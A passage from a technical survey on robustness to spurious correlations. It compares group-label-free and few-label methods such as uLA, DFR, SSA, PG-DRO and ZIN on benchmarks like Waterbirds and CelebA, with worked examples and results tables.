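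$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(h(x)_y + \eta \log \hat p(y \mid \hat y_{\text{bias}})\big)$$

where $\hat p$ comes from counting how often each class goes with each prediction, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

If the simple classifier followed the background in Waterbirds perfectly, it would predict "landbird" for 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds. With $\eta = 1$, the second term would raise the log-odds of "landbird" by $\ln(3498/56) = 4.1$ on those images during training. The final network gains little by learning the background's association with the class, because the second term already accounts for it. After training, predictions use only $h$.

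Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute uLA's advantage on the robot-arm images to the pretraining. The adjustment worked much less well on these images with predicted attributes than with the true colours, so inferring the attribute remains an unsolved problem.

### Substitutes for worst-group accuracy

Tsirigotis and colleagues also use the simple classifier for tuning. They divide the validation set into cells by true class and the classifier's prediction, then tune on the average accuracy over the cells or, when there are few classes, the lowest. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of uLA and some methods they compare it with.

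| Method | Group labels used for tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Yes | 86.7% | 77.8% |
| Logit correction | Yes | 90.5% | 88.1% |
| Tuning with an early-stopped classifier | No | 78.5% | 78.9% |
| MaskTune | No | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| uLA | No | 86.1% | 86.5% |

On CelebA, uLA came within two points of logit correction, an earlier method of the same kind that needs group labels for tuning. On Waterbirds, uLA did no better than well-tuned ERM.

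To compare the substitute criteria, suppose one Waterbirds model predicts the bird type from the background, while another correctly classifies 90% of the birds in every group. The table shows how the two models would score under each criterion, on a validation set with the training set's group proportions and on the actual Waterbirds validation set.

| Criterion | Background model, training proportions | Background model, real validation set | Bird model, either set |
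|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| Worst-class accuracy | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| Worst cell, if the simple classifier follows the background | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 0% | 90% |

If the validation set has the same group proportions as the training set, average accuracy and worst-class accuracy both select the wrong model. On the actual Waterbirds validation set, every criterion selects the right one because Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds. Tuning on Waterbirds without group labels therefore still benefits from the group knowledge used to build the validation set. This applies to both MARLA's 90.1% and uLA's 86.1%.

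Worst-class accuracy is more useful when the neglected group belongs to a rare class, as blond men do in CelebA. It rules out some of the worst hyperparameter settings, because a model that ignores the rare class scores badly. But it can't reveal poor accuracy on a group that makes up only a small part of its class, such as the waterbirds on land in the training set.

The cells can reveal such a group only if the simple classifier tends to misclassify it. If the classifier got every image right, the cells for its mistakes would be empty and the criterion would reduce to class accuracy. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this on a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small images, in which artificial corruptions were the spurious attribute. Across many settings, the criterion's correlation with accuracy on a balanced test set was 0.82 when the classifier used features learned without class labels,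 and 0.69 when the classifier came from ordinary supervised training. Both versions of the criterion are useful, but neither is close to replacing true group labels.

The criterion also treats whatever the simple classifier relies on as spurious. Lin and colleagues' two-feature example therefore applies to tuning as much as to training. If colour were the invariant feature, a developer using the cells to choose a model could pick the one that ignores colour.

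### Too few minority examples

Even correct group labels help little with tuning if the validation set contains very few minority examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) simulates this with datasets of 1,000 images, in which each minority group has 8 images for training and 2 for validation.

With two images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one setting gives a model that is right on 90% of a minority group and another gives a model that is right on 70%. The better model scores higher on two random images from that group only 43% of the time. They tie 47% of the time, and the worse model scores higher the other 10%.

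Such a small sample can be misleading. The researchers trained an ordinary model on tumour images from two of the Camelyon17 hospitals, with the hospital as the spurious feature. Its average accuracy over the four groups was 75.0% on the validation set but 55.3% on a large balanced test set. On the validation set, the model scored 100% on three groups and zero on the fourth, where one more correct image would have raised the average by 12.5 points.

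Correction methods gave uneven results under these conditions, even with the true labels. Group DRO raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 72.6% on the Camelyon17 images, but only from 72.7% to 73.0% when the task was to recognize blond hair and gender was the spurious feature.

Automatically found labels usually made results worse. The clustering method SpRAy produced labels too poor to use in four of the nine dataset versions, including both versions of the blond-hair task. People who already knew what the spurious feature was had to search extensively to find some of the usable clusters, and the researchers question whether anyone without that knowledge could find them.

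The most consistent method in the study, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses no group labels. A generative model alters each image until the classifier changes its prediction, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image goes into the training set with its original class label. The tuning criterion is "feedback accuracy", the share of alterations that change the true class. This method had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine dataset versions, including 94.5% on a set of synthetic squares where the uncorrected model scored 51.1%, but it brought no improvement on one version of Camelyon17.

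The teacher in these experiments was a model trained on data with equal numbers from every group, which a developer without group labels wouldn't have. A human expert could replace it, but would have to judge 4,000 pictures, four altered versions of each of 1,000 images.

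## What can a few group labels, or inferred ones, add?

On standard benchmarks, group labels for about 1% of the data can raise worst-group accuracy almost as much as labels for all of it. A developer can use these few labels to refit the model's last layer or to train a predictor that fills in the missing labels. These methods need a complete list of the groups, since they can't protect a group that isn't listed. They also need some labelled examples from the rarest groups, and those examples should be typical of their groups.

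### Refitting the last layer

A network's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that networks that rely on a spurious feature have often learned the invariant one too. Their ordinary Waterbirds model got 73.8% accuracy on the worst group, and 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94% even for a model trained without any images from the two small groups.

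Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), changes only the weights in the last layer:

1. Train an ordinary network on the training set, without group labels.
2. Run it on held-out examples that have group labels, and record the features that reach the last layer.
3. Keep every held-out example from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each other group.
4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced set by logistic regression. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different draws, and average the weights.

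Suppose the features reduce to two numbers, one for the bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and one for the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). Ordinary training gives them weights of 1 and 1.5. A waterbird on land then scores $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so the model calls it a landbird. In a balanced set, the background is unrelated to the type of bird, so its best weight is zero. With that weight, the waterbird's score is positive, although the features haven't changed. Real networks can behave much like this. Kirichenko and colleagues found that an image's score on Waterbirds was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

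Each balanced Waterbirds set has only 532 images, 133 from each group, while the last layer receives 2,048 features. DFR therefore uses an $\ell_1$ penalty, which sets many weights to zero. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
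| DFR, refit on training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| DFR, refit on training data, minority groups kept out of step 1 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
| DFR, refit on validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

As with ProME, refitting works best on examples the network hasn't trained on. Keeping CelebA's blond men out of the first step and using them only for the refit raised accuracy from 80.7% to 89.0%.

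*Group Robustness under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025) also studies these four datasets and attributes most of the gain from last-layer retraining to better group balance in the held-out data, even when the method has no group labels. The Waterbirds validation set is already balanced, so retraining on it has this advantage.

### When refitting can't help

The new last layer can only use information that the earlier layers pass on. Kirichenko and colleagues normally started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Without pretraining, refitting raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.9% to only 53.9%, probably because 4,795 images are too few for the network to learn what birds look like. On CelebA, which has 162,770 training images, worst-group accuracy still reached 85.0% without pretraining.

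Features can also be inadequate when the spurious feature is much simpler than the invariant one and predicts the class perfectly in training. In one test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture of a car or truck, and the model had to classify the vehicle. Refitting worked well when the digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of the training images, but not when it matched in all of them.

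A model can have good features even if its accuracy is poor before its last layer is refitted. On a dataset of coloured digits, refitting raised one model's worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80.4%. A developer with some labelled examples can check a model's features by refitting the last layer on some of them and testing it on the rest.

Sometimes the network has computed the right feature but discarded it before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore fits the new classifier to selected features from all the layers, and reports significant improvements on several benchmarks. Retraining the layers is riskier with so little data. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds validation data, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%.

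### Predicting the missing labels

DFR makes no use of group information in the large unlabelled training set. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, use the labelled examples to predict the groups of the others. Their method, SSA, works as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the spurious attribute, such as the background, on part of the labelled data. Use the rest to check it.
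2. During this training, add unlabelled examples on which the network is confident, treating its predictions as labels.
3. Predict the attribute for unlabelled examples that the network didn't train on. Repeat with different splits until every example has a prediction.
4. Train the final model by Group DRO with the predicted groups, using the labelled data for tuning.

The network becomes confident about common groups first, so a single confidence threshold in step 2 would add mostly examples from those groups. SSA sets a separate threshold for each group so that all groups contribute about equally. In one CelebA experiment, this raised the share of blond men among the examples used from 0.68% to 29.5%.

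The next table gives the share of each CelebA group whose gender the network predicted correctly.

| Labels | Training of the predictor | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,990 | Labelled images only | 90.2% | 90.3% | 97.0% | 70.4% |
| About 1,990 | Single threshold | 94.2% | 95.5% | 98.8% | 76.4% |
| About 1,990 | Separate thresholds | 89.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% | 83.6% |
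| About 990 | Labelled images only | 88.0% | 89.7% | 96.3% | 68.7% |
| About 990 | Single threshold | 92.2% | 94.2% | 98.4% | 67.8% |
| About 990 | Separate thresholds | 83.3% | 90.6% | 92.7% | 75.7% |

Predictions were always worst for blond men, the group that most needs protection. Separate thresholds found more of them but made more mistakes on other groups. CelebA has about 16 blond women for every blond man, so mislabelling even a small share of the women adds many false "blond man" labels. With about 990 labels and separate thresholds, the rates in the table imply that only 39% of "blond man" labels are correct, compared with 72% for a single threshold. SSA still reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy with these labels, and their 39% precision is much better than the 9% for JTT's error set.

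### Keeping the prediction as a probability

Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, avoid turning an uncertain prediction into a definite label. Their method, PG-DRO, divides each example among the groups in proportion to the predicted probabilities. Its loss is

$$\max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g} \sum_i Q_{ig}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_i Q_{ig}$$

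where $Q_{ig}$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$. The sum $\tilde n_g$ replaces the group's size, and $C$ is the same adjustment for small groups as in Group DRO. If every probability is 0 or 1, the loss is that of Group DRO.

Suppose a waterbird image has a loss of 2.0, and the predictor gives a probability of 0.7 that its background is land and 0.3 that it is water. The image adds $0.7 \times 2.0 = 1.4$ to the total loss of waterbirds on land and $0.3 \times 2.0 = 0.6$ to that of waterbirds on water. It adds nothing to the landbird groups, because its class is known. Let the other images bring 9.3 members with a total loss of 9.3 to the land group, and 99.7 members with a total loss of 9.97 to the water group. With $C = 1$, the two groups' terms are

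$$\text{land: } \frac{9.3 + 1.4}{10} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} = 1.39 \qquad \text{water: } \frac{9.97 + 0.6}{100} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.21$$

If the landbird groups have lower losses, the loss is 1.39, and training concentrates on waterbirds on land. The image supplies 7% of that group's weight. If the probabilities were reversed, a definite label would remove the image from the land group, whereas PG-DRO would still include it with a weight of 0.3. This helps when the image really does show a waterbird on land and the predictor is wrong.

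Ghosal and Li compared definite labels with probabilities from the same kind of predictor. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Labels for training the predictor | Waterbirds, definite | Waterbirds, probabilities | CelebA, definite | CelebA, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole validation set | 88.0% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Whole validation set, with SSA's use of unlabelled data | 89.0% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
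| 5% of validation set | 87.5% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| 5% of validation set, with SSA's use of unlabelled data | 87.1% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| None | 87.6% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% |

Using probabilities improved results by one to three points in nine of the ten comparisons. With 5% of the labels, SSA, which also uses unlabelled data, did no better than a predictor trained on the labelled images alone.

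### Assuming the worst about missing labels

Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, object to predicting sensitive attributes that people may have chosen to withhold. Their method, Worst-off DRO, considers every assignment of the unlabelled examples that is consistent with the known labels and with the estimated size of each group. It trains against the worst one:

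$$\min_\theta \max_{\hat g \in \mathcal{C}} \max_j \frac{\sum_i \hat g_{ij}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)}{\sum_i \hat g_{ij}}$$

Here $\hat g_{ij}$ is the share of example $i$ assigned to group $j$. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the assignments in which examples with group labels keep their true groups and every group's share of the data is within $\epsilon$ of its estimate. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains the true assignment, this loss is at least as large as Group DRO's loss with the true group labels, so making it small also keeps the loss on every true group small.

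The worst assignment puts the examples with the highest losses in a small group. With no labels and $\epsilon = 0$, the loss would equal CVaR with $\alpha$ set to the smallest group's share. Each known label rules out some of the assignments that make CVaR pessimistic.

Lokhande and colleagues gave the method group labels for about 10% of the training examples. The table shows accuracy on the minority group.

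| Method | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | Adult | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60% | 13% | 68% | 45% |
| Chi-square training | 65% | 10% | 68% | 39% |
| Group DRO on the labelled examples only | 44% | 36% | 67% | 40% |
| Worst-off DRO | 65% | 39% | 71% | 49% |
| Group DRO with all labels | 83% | 50% | 82% | 80% |

Except on the coloured digits, Worst-off DRO beat ERM by only 3 to 5 points. On CelebA it had 62 labelled blond men, while SSA came within 4 points of its own best result with 8. The experiments differ in other ways, but the gap is not surprising, because Worst-off DRO assigns unlabelled examples to groups by their losses and doesn't use a network's ability to usually recognize a man in a photograph.

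### How many labels are enough?

The next table shows how worst-group accuracy changes with the number of labelled validation examples. JTT uses the labels only for tuning, while SSA and PG-DRO also train on them.

| Dataset | Labels | JTT | SSA | PG-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,199 (all) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Waterbirds | About 240 | 84.0% | 88.9% | – |
| Waterbirds | About 120 | 86.9% | 88.9% | 90.3% |
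| Waterbirds | About 60 | 76.0% | 87.1% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | 19,867 (all) | 81.1% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CelebA | About 3,970 | 81.1% | 88.9% | – |
| CelebA | About 1,990 | 81.1% | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| CelebA | About 990 | 82.2% | 86.7% | 89.4% |

SSA and PG-DRO lost almost nothing when the number of labels fell by 90%, and at most about 3 points when it fell by 95%. On text, SSA scored 76.5% on MultiNLI and 69.5% on CivilComments with 5% of the validation labels, within half a point of its results with all of them.

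The number of labels from the rarest group is probably a better guide than the total number of labels. The smallest sets in the table include about 7 waterbirds on land and 8 blond men. Finding that many waterbirds on land would take about 570 labels instead of 60 if the groups had the same proportions as in the Waterbirds training set.

Lokhande and colleagues also varied the number of group labels. Worst-off DRO improved with more labels up to a point that depended on the dataset, then levelled off. Group DRO trained only on the labelled examples kept improving until it matched Group DRO trained with every label. A pessimistic method such as Worst-off DRO is therefore most useful when labels are scarce.

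### Labels missing more often in one group

Lokhande and colleagues removed labels completely at random, so every example had the same chance of keeping its label. In real records, that chance may differ between groups, for example if members of one group are less willing to state their ethnicity.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, and 300 of them have group labels.

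| | Labels missing at random | Labels missing more often in B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled patients in A | 240 (30%) | 280 (35%) |
| Labelled patients in B | 60 (30%) | 20 (10%) |
| Estimated share of B | 20% | 6.7% |
| Balancing weight for A | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| Balancing weight for B | 5 | 15 |
| B's share of all 1,000 patients after weighting | 50% | 78% |

Each group's weight is one divided by its estimated share. If the developer fills in the missing labels correctly but still computes the weights from only the recorded labels, the set that should be balanced is 78% group B. In Worst-off DRO, the error would instead make group B too small. Unless $\epsilon$ were at least 0.133, the true assignment would lie outside $\mathcal{C}$ and the guarantee would fail.

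Drawing 20 labelled patients from each group, as DFR does, balances the groups, but the patients drawn may not represent their group. Suppose half of each group has a disease, but ill people in group B are less likely to fill in the form, so only 5 of B's 20 labelled patients have the disease. Belonging to B then predicts good health in the balanced set, and the new last layer can learn this false association. Balancing every combination of group and diagnosis would remove the association, but it would still under-represent the most severely ill patients if they are the least likely to have labels.

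### When a group's contents change

*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) tested methods that use few group labels on datasets where the minority group itself changes between training and testing. In the CelebA test, which comes from Jo and colleagues, blond men wear glasses in the test set but not in training. In CivilComments, toxic comments that mention Black people always mention white people too in the test set, but never in training. The methods had group labels for at most 3% to 15% of the validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

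| Method | Coloured digits | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.6% | 25.0% | 36.8% |
| XRM | 68.8% | 51.4% | 25.9% |
| SSA | 70.0% | 58.6% | 27.4% |
| PG-DRO | 64.3% | 66.7% | 16.1% |
| Shen and colleagues | 71.7% | 76.7% | 68.2% |

On CivilComments, SSA and PG-DRO did worse than ordinary training. More group labels might not have fixed this, since Group DRO scored only 34.8% on the same test with every group label.

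Shen and colleagues extend PG-DRO by training the group predictor so that a last layer fitted with its probabilities does well on the worst group in the labelled validation data, whether or not those probabilities are accurate. They also use these data to train the network's features, so they use the labels more extensively than SSA or PG-DRO does. A penalty keeps the predicted group sizes close to those among the labelled examples, which could cause problems if labels are missing more often in one group.

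### Choosing which examples to label

Labelling images at random is an inefficient way to find a rare group. To find 50 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, a developer would have to label about 4,300 random images, or about 990 if they looked only at waterbirds. Labelling the 257 or so images in JTT's error set would also find about 50, but the first model misclassified these images, so they may not be typical of the group.

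Recent work on active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples that people label, is mostly about class labels. It is still relevant, because a newly labelled waterbird on land teaches the model that the background can mislead. The usual strategy is to label the examples on which the model is least certain. In *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Chew and Wang (2026) build on an earlier finding that this strategy selects examples where the spurious and invariant features disagree. In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) argue that the strategy fails when there are spurious features, because the model is confidently wrong about those same examples.

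Both can be right, depending on how strongly the model relies on the spurious feature. In the two-number example above, with weights of 1 for the bird and 1.5 for the background, the model gives a waterbird on land a 38% probability of being a waterbird, so a method that requests labels for uncertain examples would select it. With weights of 0 and 3, the probability would be 5%, and the method would not select it.

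Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues average the uncertainty over all images from each source, such as a region or camera, and request labels for images from the sources with the highest averages. They report higher worst-group accuracy than with standard active learning.

Chew and Wang address what happens after labelling. If 50 new examples join 5,000 old ones, they make up only 1% of the average loss, and a large network can simply memorize them. Their method keeps the new examples separate and minimizes

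$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta) + L_{\text{new}}\big(\theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\big)$$

The second term is the loss on the new examples after a training step of size $\eta$ on the old ones. It penalizes a model if learning from the old data makes it worse on the new data. The full method repeats this over several rounds of labelling. It raised minority-group accuracy by up to 29.9% on Waterbirds and 24.0% on CivilComments.

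### Labels written by models

A pretrained model can sometimes supply the group labels. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) does this with a model that represents images and text in the same space. It compares each image with written descriptions of the possible attributes, then uses the resulting groups to reweight training. Ghosal and Li also tested a predictor that needed no group-labelled examples, shown in the last row of their table above. With PG-DRO, it reached 89.4% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, within two points of a predictor trained on the whole labelled validation set. However, they chose their models by worst-group validation accuracy, so tuning probably still used some group labels.

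Inferred group labels can be accurate on average and still be wrong for much of a small group. Suppose a model identifies the background correctly in 95% of the images in every Waterbirds group. It finds 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but also labels 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water as "waterbird on land", so half of the images with that label are wrong. The errors could be worse if the model associates waterbirds with water, because it would then miss more of the waterbirds on land. A developer can estimate the share of wrong labels by checking a random sample from each predicted group by hand. Finding the missed waterbirds on land would take a much larger sample of the images labelled "waterbird on water", because so few of those labels would be wrong.

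## When do coordinates and other metadata help?

Coordinates and other metadata usually help when a model's training data cover the regions where people will use it. In a new region, a model that takes raw coordinates as an input can do worse than one that ignores them.

Developers can avoid this risk by using metadata only to divide the training data into domains. The finished model then predicts from the image alone, so it never receives an unfamiliar location as input. Using metadata as an input can improve accuracy more, but the model then needs correct metadata for every prediction.

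### Dividing the data by metadata

Pooled inputs and outcomes can't show which features are invariant, but metadata can supply the missing information. The method in *ZIN* doesn't need metadata that names each example's domain, only metadata that gives some clue to it:

1. A small network reads an example's metadata and divides the example among $K$ groups (two by default).
2. A shared classifier predicts the outcome in all the groups, and each group also gets a classifier of its own.
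3. The loss includes a penalty equal to the amount by which the groups' own classifiers beat the shared one.
4. The grouping network learns to make this penalty large, while the features and the shared classifier learn to make the total loss small.

In symbols, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi, w}\ \max_{\rho,\, w_1, \dots, w_K}\ R(w, \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ R_k(w, \Phi) - R_k(w_k, \Phi) \big]$$

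where $\Phi$ extracts the features, $w$ is the shared classifier, $w_k$ is the classifier for group $k$, and $\rho$ is the grouping network. $R$ is the average loss, and $R_k$ is the part of it that comes from group $k$.

In the earlier example, $X_1$ matches the label 75% of the time in both domains, while $X_2$ matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Suppose each data point also has a timestamp that reveals its domain. The table shows the log loss of the best classifier for each choice of features.

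| Features | Average loss | Penalty when split by time | Total with $\lambda = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.562 | 0 | 0.56 |
| $X_2$ | 0.423 | 0.0100 | 0.92 |
| Both | 0.354 | 0.0085 | 0.78 |

ERM would use both features because they give the lowest average loss. With the penalty, the invariant feature alone has the lowest total.

### The two conditions

The method works only if the metadata meet two conditions. First, they must add no information about the outcome once we know the invariant features. Second, for every spurious feature, some way of splitting the data by the metadata must change that feature's relation to the outcome.

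An extreme case shows why extra information about the outcome is harmful. If the metadata included the label, the grouping network could put each class in its own group. Each group's classifier would then be perfect, and the penalty would equal the whole average loss. The totals in the table would become 28.7, 21.6 and 18.1, so the method would select both features, as ERM does.

A spurious feature that the metadata fail to expose incurs no penalty and looks invariant, like the patch in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

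*ZIN* proves that the two conditions are sufficient and, under slightly different assumptions, necessary for the method to select exactly the invariant features. The proofs don't cover neural networks that learn their own features. Developers also can't directly check the condition about the outcome, because that requires knowing the invariant features. The practical advice is to use as much metadata as possible, but nothing that is a direct cause or effect of the outcome.

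More metadata helped in a test on CelebA, where the model predicted smiling and gender was the spurious feature. Accuracy in the worst test domain rose from 47.6% with one attribute as metadata, which was no better than ERM, to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. One of the seven attributes was "high cheekbones", which may break the condition about the outcome, since smiling raises the cheeks.

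Metadata may not help a method that isn't designed to use them. In the house-price test, the method in *ZIN* used the year of construction and had a worst squared error of 0.48, compared with 0.67 for ERM. Adding the year to EIIL raised its error slightly, from 1.39 to 1.42.

### Land cover in Africa

*In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test that compares several uses of metadata. A model uses a series of satellite measurements to classify each place as one of six types of land cover, such as grassland. The labelled training data come from outside Africa, and the metadata are climate records, such as temperature. *ZIN* uses the same test and adds latitude and longitude.

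| Method | Use of metadata | Accuracy outside Africa | Accuracy in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 75.9% | 58.3% |
| ERM | Climate as an input | 76.6% | 54.8% |
| EIIL | None | 72.6% | 64.8% |
| ZIN | Climate to form groups | 72.6% | 62.5% |
| ZIN | Location to form groups | 72.2% | 66.1% |
| Pre-training | Climate as something to predict | 72.5% | 61.0% |
| In-N-Out | Climate as an input and something to predict | 77.4% | 61.5% |

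Climate data lowered accuracy in Africa by 3.5 points when used as an input, but raised it by 4.2 points when ZIN used the same data to form groups. As an input, climate lets the model learn how climate is related to land cover in other regions, which may be misleading in Africa. ZIN's final model doesn't receive the climate data and only learns to avoid features whose relation to land cover varies with climate.

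Location may work better than climate for forming groups because, as *ZIN* points out, climate helps to predict land cover. Some useful features then look unstable across climate groups, and the model stops using them. This explanation is plausible, but location may have the same problem, since deserts and forests also occur in particular places. EIIL, which used no metadata, came within 1.3 points of the best result, so using location was only slightly better than inferring the groups here.

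The last two methods in the table use metadata as a training target. Xie and colleagues first train a network to predict climate from the satellite measurements, using unlabelled data that include African examples, and then train it to predict land cover. In-N-Out adds a second model that takes climate as an input. This model is more accurate outside Africa, and its predictions there serve as extra labels for the final model, which doesn't take climate as an input. Xie and colleagues prove that, for a linear version of the problem, this pre-training never increases the expected error, however the inputs shift. Both methods need unlabelled examples from the new region, whereas ZIN does not.

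### Too many domains

Time and location are continuous, so a developer could divide them into any number of domains. In *Continuous Invariance Learning*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) show that the usual invariant methods fail when domains are very narrow. They split the two domains of a coloured-digit dataset into more and more parts without adding images. With 1,024 parts, each had about 49 images, and IRMv1's test accuracy was 50.4%, close to random guessing.

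This happens because, with few images per domain, chance differences between the domains' losses outweigh the real ones. They prove that this noise can lead a method that penalizes the variance of the losses to prefer the spurious feature once the number of domains exceeds a multiple of the square root of the number of examples.

Their own method predicts an example's time instead of its label. One network uses only the features, and another uses the features and the label. If the features are invariant, knowing the label shouldn't improve the prediction. The method needs enough examples in each class but not at each moment. Its accuracy with 1,024 parts was 67.2%. Merging neighbouring times into larger domains is simpler, but the developer may not know where the spurious relation changes.

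### Location encoders

Most models that take coordinates as input use the sine and cosine of longitude instead of the raw angle. The longitudes 179° and −179° are only two degrees apart, but the numbers differ by 358. Their sines (0.017 and −0.017) and cosines (both about −1) are close.

A location encoder turns latitude and longitude into a long vector. According to *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders* (2026), it usually combines a fixed formula that expands the coordinates into more numbers with a network that learns from data about places. *CartoVec* (2026), for example, converts latitude and longitude to a point on a sphere and takes sines and cosines of the point's three coordinates at 20 frequencies. Together with the three coordinates, this gives 123 numbers, which a network reduces to 64.

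Some location encoders are pretrained on images with known locations. GeoCLIP was trained on Flickr photographs and SatCLIP on satellite images. Training makes a location's vector more similar to the vector of an image from that location than to the vectors of other images. The location vector can then carry information about a place, such as whether it is built up, even when no image of the place is available.

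A location encoder's output vector depends on only two coordinates, however long the vector is. *LoCA* (2026) proves that the vector's intrinsic dimension is at most two for any encoder whose output changes at a limited rate. A flexible model can therefore use the vector to identify each location and memorize the training data from there, instead of using the information about the place that the encoder has captured.

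### Adding location to an image model

Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, combine a location encoder $e$ with an image network $g$. For an image $x$ with coordinates $s$, outcome $y$ and group label $d$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(F(g(x), e(s)),\, y\big) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}}\big(h(e(s)),\, d\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for a prediction that uses both image and location. In the second term, a small classifier $h$ predicts the group, such as the continent, from the location vector. This encourages the encoder to give places in the same group similar vectors. Developers discard $h$ after training, so the finished model needs coordinates but no group label.

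The encoder is either GeoCLIP or a simpler one called WRAP, which starts from the sines and cosines of latitude and longitude. Both have a trainable network on top, but GeoCLIP's original weights stay fixed. The module $F$, which fuses the image and location, has four versions:

- Concatenation joins the two vectors and applies one linear layer.
- FiLM multiplies each image feature by one number and adds another, both computed from the location vector.
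- Geo Priors gives each class one score from the image and another from the location, then multiplies them.
- D3G has a separate classifier for each group and uses the location to decide how much weight each one gets.

When $\alpha = 0$, the loss doesn't use the group label, so the first three versions can train without it. D3G still needs group labels because each of its classifiers is specific to a labelled group.

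D3G comes from Yao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*. In its original form, the prediction for a new domain $t$ is

$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_d a_{dt}\, f^{(d)}(x)}{\sum_d a_{dt}}$$

where $f^{(d)}$ is the classifier for training domain $d$, and $a_{dt}$ measures how closely the two domains are related. Suppose that, for an image from Tanzania, the Kenyan classifier gives a probability of 0.9 with a weight of 0.8, and the Japanese classifier gives 0.4 with a weight of 0.2. The prediction is then $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. A further loss term trains the other domains' classifiers, weighted in this way, to predict each training example too.

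The weights combine a fixed measure, such as the distance between countries, with a learned one. On satellite images from 18 Asian countries, worst-group accuracy was 26.9% with equal weights, 27.4% with fixed weights and 28.1% with both fixed and learned weights. It was 21.2% with learned weights alone, so the metadata didn't help without some prior idea of which countries were similar. Crasto and Rolf's version computes the learned weights from each image's own coordinates, so two images from the same country can get different weights.

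### Results with and without group labels

Crasto and Rolf tested FMoW, PovertyMap and two collections of photographs, iNat-Biomes and YFCC. iNat-Biomes has 8,142 species, and its groups are 14 biomes, such as tundra and mangroves. YFCC has photographs from the United States in 100 classes, with urban and rural groups. The table shows worst-group performance, measured by correlation for PovertyMap and accuracy for the others. All the versions with location use GeoCLIP, and those with group labels include the domain-prediction loss.

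| Method | Group labels in training | FMoW | PovertyMap | iNat-Biomes | YFCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 47.6% | 0.45 | 53.1% | 48.1% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 50.0% | 0.41 | 51.5% | 48.2% |
| D3G without coordinates | Yes | 50.4% | 0.37 | 52.3% | 48.2% |
| Concatenation | No | 52.8% | 0.53 | 70.7% | 49.2% |
| FiLM | No | 49.9% | 0.57 | 43.9% | 46.3% |
| Concatenation | Yes | 52.0% | 0.54 | 71.1% | 49.2% |
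| FiLM | Yes | 51.7% | 0.57 | 49.8% | 46.2% |
| D3G | Yes | 55.8% | 0.46 | 55.1% | 48.2% |

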